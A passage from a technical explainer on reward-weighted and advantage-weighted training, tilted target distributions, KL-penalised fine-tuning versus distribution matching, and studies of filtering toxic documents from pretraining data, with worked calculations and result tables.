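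It is easiest to calculate how much data tilting effectively discards when the scores come from a reward model, because they spread out more evenly than toxicity scores do. Suppose the rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Tilting then raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$, while the effective share of the data, a standard measure of how much of a weighted sample still counts, falls to $e^{-\sigma^2/\beta^2}$. With $\beta=\sigma$, the average rises by one standard deviation and 37% of the data remains effective. With $\beta=\sigma/2$, it rises by two and less than 2% remains. With $\beta=\sigma/3$, it rises by three and about 0.01% remains. Training at that last setting would waste nearly all the computation, and a few high-scoring documents would dominate each step.

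The right $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio $R/\beta$ enters the weight. Peters and Schaal adjusted theirs during learning by setting $1/\tau$, which corresponds to $\beta$, to the weighted average cost of the recorded commands. This made learning four times faster in a small test problem. The rule would not suit the 2% example, because starting from $\beta=1$ gives a weighted average cost of 0.0075, and using that as the new $\beta$ gives a bad sentence a weight of about $10^{-58}$, which amounts to masking. Peng and colleagues found that a fixed $\beta$ worked well enough, and Korbak and colleagues also fixed theirs.

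### What the baseline changes

AWR subtracts $V$ from the reward before exponentiating. If $V$ depends only on the preceding text $c$, it is the same number for every token that could come next, and it comes out of the sum as a common factor:

$$-\sum_t d(t\mid c)\,\bar w(c,t)\,e^{-V(c)/\beta}\log p(t\mid c)=e^{-V(c)/\beta}\times L_{\text{RWR}}(c)$$

Here $\bar w(c,t)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the segments that continue $c$ with token $t$, and $L_{\text{RWR}}(c)$ is the RWR loss in that context. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum, so the two methods have the same optimum in every context. They weight contexts differently, which matters when a model has too few parameters to reach the optimum in all of them.

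The difference is visible in four kinds of context that have different proportions of bad continuations ($R=-1$), with $\beta=1$. The last two columns give the average weight of the text in each context, where $V$ is the average reward in that context.

| Bad continuations in the corpus | In the target | Average weight, RWR | Average weight, AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.75% | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 27% | 0.68 | 1.13 |
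| 90% | 77% | 0.43 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.37 | 1.00 |

RWR gives less weight to contexts where most of the text is bad, including the good continuations there. This is a drawback because hostile threads are where the model most needs to learn that a civil reply is possible. AWR weights every context roughly equally, with a little extra where the outcome is least certain. A baseline of $\beta\log Z(c)$ would make the average weight exactly 1 in every context. Hugging Face's *A2POTrainer* documentation, which covers a newer method that regresses on advantages, describes estimating this baseline for each prompt by sampling several answers and scoring them.

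AWR also distributes the discount differently within a sentence, applying it mainly to tokens whose preceding text doesn't yet predict the reward. For example, if "He is an idiot and everyone knows it" has $R=-1$, RWR gives every token a weight of 0.37. Under AWR, $V$ is close to zero up to the word "an", since most sentences that begin this way are harmless, so the tokens up to and including "idiot" have a weight of about 0.37. Once "idiot" is part of the preceding text, $V$ falls to about $-1$ and the advantage is near zero, so "and everyone knows it" has a weight near 1.

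Peng and colleagues called the baseline crucial, and it greatly improved their results, even though it doesn't affect the ideal optimum. Returns differ far more between their states than between contexts in a corpus. A simulated runner about to fall has a much lower return than one in mid-stride, whatever it does next, and without a baseline the regression would give almost no weight to the falling states. With rewards between $-1$ and 0 and $\beta=1$, RWR can weight one context at most 2.7 times as heavily as another. The baseline therefore has less to correct, which fits the finding that RWR and AWR obtained similar results on text, both only slightly better than standard pretraining.

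### When the baseline includes the current token

The argument that $V$ cancels fails if the value function's input includes the current token. In that case, the more accurate $V$ is, the less the reward affects the model. Suppose $V$ predicts perfectly. When the token is "idiot", $R$ and $V$ are both $-1$, so the advantage is zero and the weight is 1. A harmless word in its place has $R=0$ and $V=0$, so its weight is also 1. The model therefore learns to write the insult as often as it appears in the corpus.

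Which case applies in the 2023 comparison depends on which output $V$ is computed from. In a transformer, the type of network these models use, the output at each position already takes that position's token into account, and the prediction for a token comes from the output one position earlier. AWR works as intended if $V$ also comes from that earlier output. Korbak and colleagues write the value as $V(x^i_j)$, with the current token as its argument. Read literally, this is the faulty version, but the argument may only label the position. We can't tell from their results, because AWR would also have performed poorly with the correct version at the values of $\beta$ they used.

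### The values of β in the 2023 comparison

The published formulas divide the reward by $\beta$, but some code does not. For example, trlX multiplies the advantage by its $\beta$, so a larger value makes the weights more extreme. The table shows how much the difference would matter for the settings that Korbak and colleagues list. It compares the weight of a bad segment with that of a clean one in the same context, so any baseline that depends only on preceding text cancels out. The private-data example is an invented 100-character sentence with one detected item, and the code example is an invented 40-character line with one style violation.

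| Segment | R | Method | β | Relative weight if β divides | If β multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentence | −1 | RWR and AWR | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Private detail | −0.01 | RWR | 10 | 0.999 | 0.905 |
| Private detail | −0.01 | AWR | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| Style violation | −0.025 | RWR | 10 | 0.998 | 0.78 |
| Style violation | −0.025 | AWR | 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 |

For private data and code, the weights are nearly flat under either convention. Rewards counted per character are so small that dividing them by 10, or even by 0.1, gives good and bad text almost the same weight. If 2% of the corpus were sentences with a private detail, the ideal RWR target for private data would still contain 2.00% of them with division and 1.81% with multiplication. Giving such a sentence a weight of 0.1 would have required a $\beta$ of about 0.004. Korbak and colleagues used values on that scale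 elsewhere in the same study, when they searched for prompts that provoke bad output. They sampled earlier prompts in proportion to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, with $\beta=0.1$ for toxicity and 0.001 for the other two tasks.

The settings for each loss were chosen using both the misalignment score and the KL divergence from GPT-3. Uniform weights do well on KL divergence because they keep the model close to one trained with ordinary pretraining. The weak results of RWR and AWR on these two tasks are therefore poor evidence against weighting in general.

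The toxicity setting is less certain. The paper lists $\beta=1$ for RWR, but the card for the released model, *keen_clarke* on Hugging Face, lists $\beta=10$. If this $\beta$ divides the reward, a toxic sentence would have a weight of 0.905, and the 2% in the example would fall only to 1.81%. If it multiplies the reward, the weight would be 0.00005, and the loss would work almost like masking. RWR achieved only a small improvement, which fits division better.

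RWR may also have lost capability on this task because it made fewer updates. According to the card, the RWR model trained on 1,024 sequences per step for 3,147 steps. Standard pretraining used 64 sequences per step on the same amount of text, or about 50,000 steps. Both used the same learning rate, so the RWR model had a sixteenth as many updates of similar size. On private data, where RWR used the same batch size as standard pretraining, its performance on language-understanding tests fell much less. Korbak and colleagues chose the batch size separately for each loss function, based on training loss, so the toxicity result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

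Korbak and colleagues describe their RWR implementation as the AWR objective with $\alpha=1$. This removes the term that trains $V$, but $V$ remains in the exponent of the published formula. The two losses match only if the code also drops $V$ or holds it constant. Otherwise, an untrained $V$ would add noise to the weights.

Peng and colleagues capped their weights because a few very large ones could make the gradients explode. The text formulas have no such cap. RWR doesn't need one, since rewards of zero or less keep every weight at or below 1. AWR's weights have no such limit, because the linear layer that estimates $V$ can output any number. At $\beta=0.1$, the setting for private data, an early estimate of $V=-1$ for a clean sentence would give it a weight of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A cap would prevent this, but a capped weight no longer splits into a reward factor and a baseline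 factor, so the baseline would not cancel and AWR's optimum could differ from RWR's.

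## Matching a tilted distribution or maximising reward

RWR reaches its tilted target by weighting text that people wrote. Developers who fine-tune a pretrained model usually score the model's own output instead, and train the model to earn higher scores with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The solution to this objective is also a tilted distribution.

### The solution of the penalised objective

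Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the pretrained model, called the base model, gives to a text $x$, and let $p(x)$ be its probability under the model in training. The objective is the average reward of the model's own output, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model to the base model:

$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,R(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{a(x)}$$

Now define a target $q(x)=a(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}/Z$, which is RWR's target with the base model in place of the corpus. Taking logarithms gives $R(x)=\beta\log\frac{q(x)}{a(x)}+\beta\log Z$. When this replaces $R(x)$ in the objective, $a(x)$ cancels:

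$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Training can't change $\beta\log Z$, so the objective is highest when the divergence from $p$ to $q$ is zero, which means $p=q$. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* and point out that earlier work had mentioned the solution without deriving it.

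Suppose that a base model writes bad sentences ($R=-1$) 2% of the time and that $\beta=1$.

| Model | Bad sentences | Average reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged base model | 2% | −0.0200 | 0 | −0.0200 |
| Tilted target | 0.75% | −0.0075 | 0.0053 | −0.0127 |
| Never writes a bad sentence | 0% | 0 | 0.0202 | −0.0202 |

At this setting, a model that has stopped writing bad sentences does slightly worse than one that hasn't changed. With $\beta=0.2$, the first model would do much better than the second.

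Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This distribution collapse would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a model that only writes the single best sentence. For example, if the reward penalises toxicity, a model that answers everything with "Thank you" gets the maximum reward.

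### Two directions of the divergence

The derivation gives the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is the divergence from the model $p$ to the target $q$. Likelihood training, weighted or not, minimises the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. Both are zero at $p=q$, so the choice between them matters only when the model can't represent the target, and then the effect is large.

In a toy example, a model writes two-word replies and chooses the language of each word independently, so it can learn only how often to use French. The target is half English replies and half French ones, with very few that mix the two.

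| Reply | Target | Best model by forward KL | Best model by reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words English | 49% | 25% | 95.3% |
| One word of each | 2% | 50% | 4.7% |
| Both words French | 49% | 25% | 0.06% |

The forward KL averages over texts from the target. Half of those are French replies, so the model must cover them, and as a result half of its output is a jumble that the target almost never produces. The reverse KL averages over the model's own output, so it penalises the jumble heavily but doesn't penalise a model for leaving out French. A model that writes almost entirely in French scores equally well. These behaviours are usually called mass-covering and mode-seeking, respectively.

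Neither matching a tilted distribution nor maximising reward is always preferable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that mode-seeking can be more desirable when a developer wants to imitate some aspects of demonstrations and discard others. For example, a model that covers all the demonstrations and so occasionally produces abuse may be worse than one with a narrower range of polite replies.

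### Constraints on averages

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from the target and leave reward out of its definition. A developer lists features of text, such as whether a biography is about a woman, and states what the average of each feature should be. An average of 100% is a rule for every single text. An average of 50% is a rule about the output as a whole, which no one text can satisfy or break. Among all the distributions that meet the constraints, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence to the base model. It has the form

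$$q(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Z},\qquad P(x)=a(x)\,e^{\lambda_1\phi_1(x)+\lambda_2\phi_2(x)+\dots}$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is a number to be found. If every constraint is a rule for single texts, the formula reduces to $P(x)=a(x)\,b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is 1 for a text that obeys all the rules and 0 otherwise. This is the target that an ideal filter teaches, with the base model in place of the corpus.

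To find the $\lambda$s, Khalifa and colleagues sample from the base model, weight each sample by its exponential factor, and adjust the $\lambda$s until the weighted averages are close to the targets. In their main example, the base model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Reaching 50% requires multiplying the probability of each biography of a woman by 12.5 relative to the others, so $\lambda=\ln 12.5\approx 2.53$.

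$P$ is an energy-based model, meaning a function that gives every text a non-negative number without the numbers adding up to one. It can show that one text should be three times as likely as another, but it can't write anything. A language model therefore has to learn to imitate it, using an algorithm called distributional policy gradients (DPG). One step works as follows:

1. Sample a text $x$ from a proposal model $s$, which at the start is the base model.
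2. Raise the log-probability of $x$ under the model in training, with weight $P(x)/s(x)$.
3. From time to time, estimate whether the trained model is now closer to the target than $s$ is, and if so, make it the new proposal.

The weight corrects for sampling from a distribution other than $q$, so on average the model trains as if the samples came from $q$. DPG therefore minimises the forward KL. When the base model is the proposal, a biography of a woman has a weight of 12.5 and any other has a weight of 1, which amounts to reward-weighted training on the model's own text. Updating the proposal is essential for rare features. The base model used the word "amusing" in about 6 texts out of 100,000, so if every text had to contain it, only about one sample in 17,000 would have a non-zero weight.

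### What the fine-tuning runs found

Khalifa and colleagues tested 17 rules on GPT-2. Each rule required that a single text contain a given word, that it contain a word from a topic list, or that a classifier assign it to a certain class. The study compared DPG with maximising the reward alone, maximising it with a KL penalty, and maximising the target formula $P(x)$ itself as the reward.

The methods differ most clearly in 10,000 samples from each model trained to write "very positive" text. The run that maximised $P(x)$ produced one sentence, a thank-you to supporters of local journalism, 10,000 times. The penalised run produced the same sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times. The DPG samples that the paper prints each occurred once. $P$ works well as a target distribution but badly as a reward, because its highest value usually belongs to a single text. Across all 17 rules, the penalised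 run earned slightly more reward than DPG, but its outputs were less diverse and its training was much less stable. DPG stayed closest to the base model, but some of its outputs still broke the rules at the end of training.

Only DPG was suited to the constraints on averages.

| Constraint | Feature | Desired | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the biographies about women | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
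| Four professions rebalanced | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Only scientists, half of them women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Every feature moved in the right direction, but where a large increase was wanted, the result fell well short of the desired level. Some of the shortfall may come from the target distribution itself. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting the $\lambda$s once the squared error was below 0.01, which for a single constraint allows the average to be off by up to ten percentage points.

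Another part comes from noise, because a few samples with large weights dominate each update. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting a baseline from the weight, as reinforcement learning algorithms do. The average of $P(x)/p(x)$ over a model's own samples is $Z$ for any model, so $Z$ can serve as the baseline and needs estimating only once. They ran ten tasks on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. When the task was to use the word "amazing", with 256 samples per step, the version with a baseline reached a 50% success rate after a million samples, and the version without one never did.

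### Reading the reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the tilted target as the result of Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs using evidence. The base model is the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence that a text is acceptable, and the target is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty is then variational inference, which searches a limited family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

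When rewards are zero or less, sampling texts from the base model and keeping each with probability $e^{R/\beta}$ gives exact samples from the tilted distribution. At $\beta=1$, this keeps 37% of the texts with the worst reward, $R=-1$, so a bad classifier score counts as only weak evidence against a text.

According to Korbak, Perez and Buckley, the practical benefit is that defining the target and approximating it become separate problems that can fail separately. If an RWR model trained at $\beta=1$ still writes bad sentences at a third of the original rate, the target is wrong and better optimisation won't help. If a model writes one of two sentences 80% of the time, as in the journalism example, the approximation has failed, because the tilted target keeps most of the base model's variety.

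They also argue that the penalised method works because of the divergence penalty, not the reward, since reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, while matching a target by the forward KL works and isn't reinforcement learning. This is persuasive about fluency and diversity but, as they concede, doesn't help a developer choose $\beta$. Their view also leaves unexplained a regularity they list, that reward in one set of experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Tilting may account for it. In the earlier bell-curve calculation, tilting raised the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and the target's divergence from the untilted distribution is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the divergence. This would explain the experimental pattern if the half-trained models resembled targets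 with a larger $\beta$.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a different doubt. It accepts the Bayesian result but reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. At the same divergence, the penalties allow more measured reward but no more true reward. A run that stops early hasn't reached the posterior, so the theorem describes the distribution that training is moving towards, not the model that developers release.

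### Other ways to measure the mismatch

A developer can keep the same target distribution and change the divergence used to approximate it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) generalises DPG to f-divergences, which measure the mismatch between two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities. They include both directions of KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Each divergence corresponds to a different "pseudo-reward" for a sampled text. The values below are shifted so that a perfect match scores zero.

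| Model's probability for the text | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | +99 | +4.6 | +3.9 |
| Equal to the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 times too high | −0.99 | −4.6 | −0.68 |
| Above zero, target is zero | −1 | −∞ | −0.69 |

Under the forward KL, a single text to which the model gives too little probability can outweigh a whole batch of others, which causes the noise. Under the reverse KL, the largest values are penalties, which push the model away from texts that are unlikely under the target.

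Go and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with a classifier for positive sentiment. Their reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability, with $\beta=0.1$, so the target is proportional to the base model times that probability to the tenth power. Training by the reverse KL, which is equivalent to maximising reward with a penalty, gave the most positive text, but it moved the model furthest from the base model and gave output with low entropy, meaning little variety. It did well only on the reverse KL itself. The other objectives reduced every divergence the researchers measured, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The ordering stayed about the same as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

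In another of their tests, the model's text had to contain a given word. Models trained with the forward KL ended further from the target than models trained with other divergences, even when measured by the forward KL. Larger batches helped only partly. Go and colleagues also built a target that the model could represent exactly. Training with the reverse KL still caused a sharp early drop in variety, but the model then recovered and covered the rest of the target. The narrowing in the ordinary runs therefore seems to come partly from models that can't fit their targets.

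*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment with a larger model and a clearer measure of lost variety. The researchers trained a prover with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check, and tested it on 200 others. They trained it to match the base model with every incorrect proof removed, using a family of divergences with a parameter $\alpha$, where 0 gives the forward KL and 1 the reverse. They then counted how many problems the model solved in one attempt and in 256. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, solved many more than the base model in one attempt, but the base model overtook it at 16 attempts. On one problem GRPO wrote 16 identical proofs. With $\alpha=0.25$ the model solved the most problems in 256 attempts and still solved more than the base model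 in one.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of variety, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate the divergence's effect. The standard GRPO run had no KL penalty, so any distribution over correct proofs scored equally well, including one that always produced the same proof. A GRPO run with a strong penalty kept most of its ability on hard problems. The setting $\alpha=0.999$ behaved like plain GRPO, but the pseudo-reward there is almost the same for a neglected correct proof as for an overused one, so it also gives hardly any incentive to vary the proofs.

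### Is reward maximisation a special case?

Korbak claims in his thesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching, which he calls strictly more general. The special-case claim is a theorem when there is a KL penalty with $\beta$ above zero, because the objective then always equals a constant minus a divergence from a fixed target. The result also had practical consequences. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the tilted formula for the reward and found that $Z$, which is hard to compute, cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. This let them train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

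The claim is weaker without the penalty. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) still finds an implicit target for plain reward maximisation, but that target depends on the current model. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is the current model's output restricted to successes. Because the target changes at every step, it doesn't determine what the final model should look like. Many runs, including the main GRPO run on Lean, maximise reward without the penalty.

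Whether distribution matching is "strictly more general" than reward maximisation depends on what one compares. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues argue that reward maximisation can't express a constraint such as half the biographies being about women, because a reward scores one text at a time. But a reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman and 0 for any other, with $\beta=1$, has exactly that distribution as its solution. More generally, any target $q$ that gives a positive probability to every text the base model $a$ can write is the solution for the reward $\beta\log\frac{q(x)}{a(x)}$. The reward view doesn't provide a way to find the number 2.53, which depends on how often the base model already writes about women and doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of a biography. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) address this in *MaD-RL* by designing reinforcement learning rewards that steer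 an attribute of the model's outputs towards a stated distribution.

Distribution matching is more general in two other ways. It allows targets that give some texts a probability of zero. The reverse KL is infinite there, and a penalised reward can only approximate such a target by making $\beta$ small. Distribution matching also allows divergences other than the reverse KL. The DPG update looks like reinforcement learning with a reward of $P(x)/p(x)$, but the average of that reward is $Z$ for every model, so the update cannot be maximising it.

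Researchers also disagree about whether matching is the right aim. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) argues that it is the wrong aim for question answering, because a user wants a correct answer, and reproducing a whole distribution of answers is harder and may be impossible for the model at hand. Korbak, Perez and Buckley answer this kind of objection by arguing that a full distribution lets developers measure a model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. The objection is stronger for questions with one right answer than for pretraining, where the model has to learn to write all kinds of text.

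### When the data replaces the base model

At the start of pretraining there is no base model to stay close to, so the data distribution $d(x)$ takes its place, and the target is the same as RWR's.

In pretraining, the forward KL is easy to use because the corpus supplies the samples, but the reverse KL is nearly unusable because it needs the value of $d(x)$ for text that the model has just written. In fine-tuning, a developer can compute $a(x)$ by running the base model, but nobody can compute the probability of a new sentence under the process that produced the web. The only remedy is to train a model of $d$ first, which is ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Rewarding generated text during pretraining therefore requires some other restraint, such as the ordinary likelihood loss on the corpus.

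DPG samples a rare feature more and more often as its proposal model approaches the target, but in pretraining the proposal is a fixed corpus, which contains the feature at the same rate on every pass. This hardly matters for removing bad text that makes up 2% of the data, because the other 98% keeps nearly its full weight. Encouraging a rare good quality takes much more computation, since most of it goes to text with almost no weight. Constraints on averages are easier to carry over to pretraining. If 7.4% of the biographies in a corpus are about women, weighting them 12.5 times as heavily as the others makes them half of the biographies in the target distribution.

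Fine-tuning also scores new text that the model writes, including any new kind of abuse, whereas a loss on corpus text scores only what people wrote and relies on the model to generalise. Masking, filtering and weighting all use the forward KL, so a small model trained with them should cover its target but also put probability on text that the target makes unlikely, as the toy model did with its half-English, half-French replies. The divergence experiments all started from pretrained models, so they don't measure this effect when training starts from random weights.

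## Training runs that drop low-scoring documents

Score-based filtering changes only the corpus, so researchers can test it by pretraining one model on every document and another on only the documents that pass. The filtered model has to continue prompts unlike anything it trained on, and it is not trained on whatever else the rejected documents contained. Korbak and colleagues included filtering in their 2023 comparison, and several other groups have tested it on toxicity with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

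### Toxic output straight after pretraining

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the AI company Cohere used a language model as the filter in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text. They then wrote trigger phrases, which are short statements of views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. To score a document, they appended each phrase to an excerpt from the document's opening and computed the probability that the model gave the phrase. A racist slogan, for example, is more likely to follow racist text than unrelated text. They dropped every document for which any phrase had a log-likelihood above −4. This filter and a blocklist of words together made the corpus 3.7% smaller.

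355-million-parameter models trained on the filtered corpus had consistently lower maximum toxicity scores than models trained on all the text or on text filtered only with the blocklist. The filter was imprecise, though. Eleven employees read a sample of documents and judged 9.4% of those marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. Another 5.9% of the marked documents described or argued against hateful views, and 83% were harmless.

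Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, removed much more text. At DeepMind, they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on three subsets of it that left out documents with Perspective API scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The researchers then sampled 25 continuations of each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5. They also measured the loss on held-out C4 documents.

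| Documents kept | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on the least toxic documents | Loss on the most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The model trained on the cleanest 22% of C4 still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 41% of the toxic prompts, down from 87%. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, this would mean that the share of continuations that were toxic fell from about 8% to about 2%.

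Some of the outputs still scored as toxic after filtering may not be toxic. Human raters agreed that filtering reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Developers can get a similar reduction without retraining. Welbl and colleagues let the unfiltered model try each continuation up to four times, stopping when a second classifier passed one, and its toxicity rate on toxic prompts fell to 31%.

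### The cost on ordinary text

The mildest of these filters did little to worsen predictions of harmless text, but the strictest raised the loss by 7% even on the least toxic documents. The model trained with the strictest filter had about the same overall loss as an unfiltered model less than a third its size (417 million parameters). Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters still found its text about as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered model's.

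A filtered model might do worse on benchmarks only because the benchmarks contain toxic text. Ngo and colleagues tested this on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where they found blocklisted words in 2.3% of the test examples. They trained two models with 128 million parameters, and the one trained on blocklist-filtered text had a perplexity 10% higher on the benchmark (80.4 against 73.1). The gap was still 10% after they removed the examples with blocklisted words. By contrast, the model in the earlier example that mutes an insult improved on clean text. It lost only the insult, whereas a document filter also discards the ordinary sentences around it.

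Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering pretraining data affects question answering. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, then fine-tuned each one on the test tasks. Toxicity filters that kept 98%, 86% and 61% of the data changed the average score by +0.2%, −1.2% and −2.7%. They acknowledge that the decline may come from having less data. But their quality filters, which removed the pages least like Wikipedia and books, raised the average by 2.5% when they kept 91% of the data and by 0.7% when they kept only 46%. The effect of filtering must therefore also depend on which documents are removed.

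Toxic documents are good training material in other respects. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average and had higher quality scores than the least toxic documents. Books scored high on quality, and also on toxicity because novels contain swearing and sex. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of the Pile, another large corpus, their model produced less toxic text but was 2.7% worse at question answering.

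The thresholds in these studies aren't comparable, even though both studies applied Perspective API to a corpus called C4. In Welbl and colleagues' version, 0.6% of documents scored 0.5 or more, but a 0.5 threshold removed 24% of the data in Longpre and colleagues' version. Welbl and colleagues' version had already been filtered to remove pages containing words on a list of obscenities, and the other had not. If one group counted documents and the other counted text, the length of toxic documents may account for more of the gap. These differences still don't easily explain a fortyfold gap, so the two groups may also have scored long documents differently.

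### Dialects and topics

Filtering removes more text by and about some groups of people than others. Welbl and colleagues compared tweets in African American English with tweets in what they call White-aligned English. The unfiltered model already predicted the African American English tweets worse, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, probably because African American English makes up only 0.07% of C4's documents. Filtering widened this gap. It also created a gap between Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors, which the unfiltered model had predicted equally well. Among the ethnic groups they studied, loss increased most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

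Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in four methods applied after pretraining to GPT-2 medium, a model with about 355 million parameters. One method was further training on non-toxic comments, which amounts to filtering after pretraining. Another, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier as it generates text, multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities. A third method had adjustable strength. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English at zero strength, and almost 400 times as high at the highest strength.

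The cause that Xu and colleagues identify also applies to pretraining filters, though these numbers don't measure what such filters do. Annotators who don't know African American English often mark it as toxic, and because many abusive comments target minorities, classifiers learn to associate the names of those groups with abuse. Corpus builders still use such classifiers. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of four pretraining filters, the recipe for the open corpus Dolma includes a toxicity classifier trained on comment data from Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective API.

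The loss gaps may also understate the bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it raises the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $\ln(1/\epsilon)/n$. If a filter let through only one in a hundred texts about women, the model would almost never write about women, yet the loss on a hundred-token text about a woman would rise by at most 0.046 per token. That is much less than the 0.17 that the strictest training filter added on harmless documents. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar problems affect filtered training data.

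Automatic scores can also exaggerate a difference between dialects. After strict filtering, the model's continuations contained toxic text for 22% of prompts taken from African American English tweets and 14% of prompts in White-aligned English, according to Perspective API. Human raters found similarly low toxicity for both.

### Recognising toxicity, and removing it later

A model that has seen little abusive text may also be worse at identifying it. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three collections of labelled hateful or offensive text. The models with the most heavily filtered pretraining data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. A model pretrained on data with the least toxic documents removed was the best at recognising it. Welbl and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. A simple classifier using the internal representations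 of their most strictly filtered model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.73, down from 0.78.

Longpre and colleagues therefore recommended keeping toxic text in pretraining and curbing toxic output afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the stronger claim that toxic text makes the later step work better. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then applied several treatments to reduce toxicity, including steering, which shifts the activity of 30 of the model's attention heads away from a direction associated with toxic text. Perspective API scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the score for the model without 4chan, then for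 the model with 10% 4chan.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
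| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

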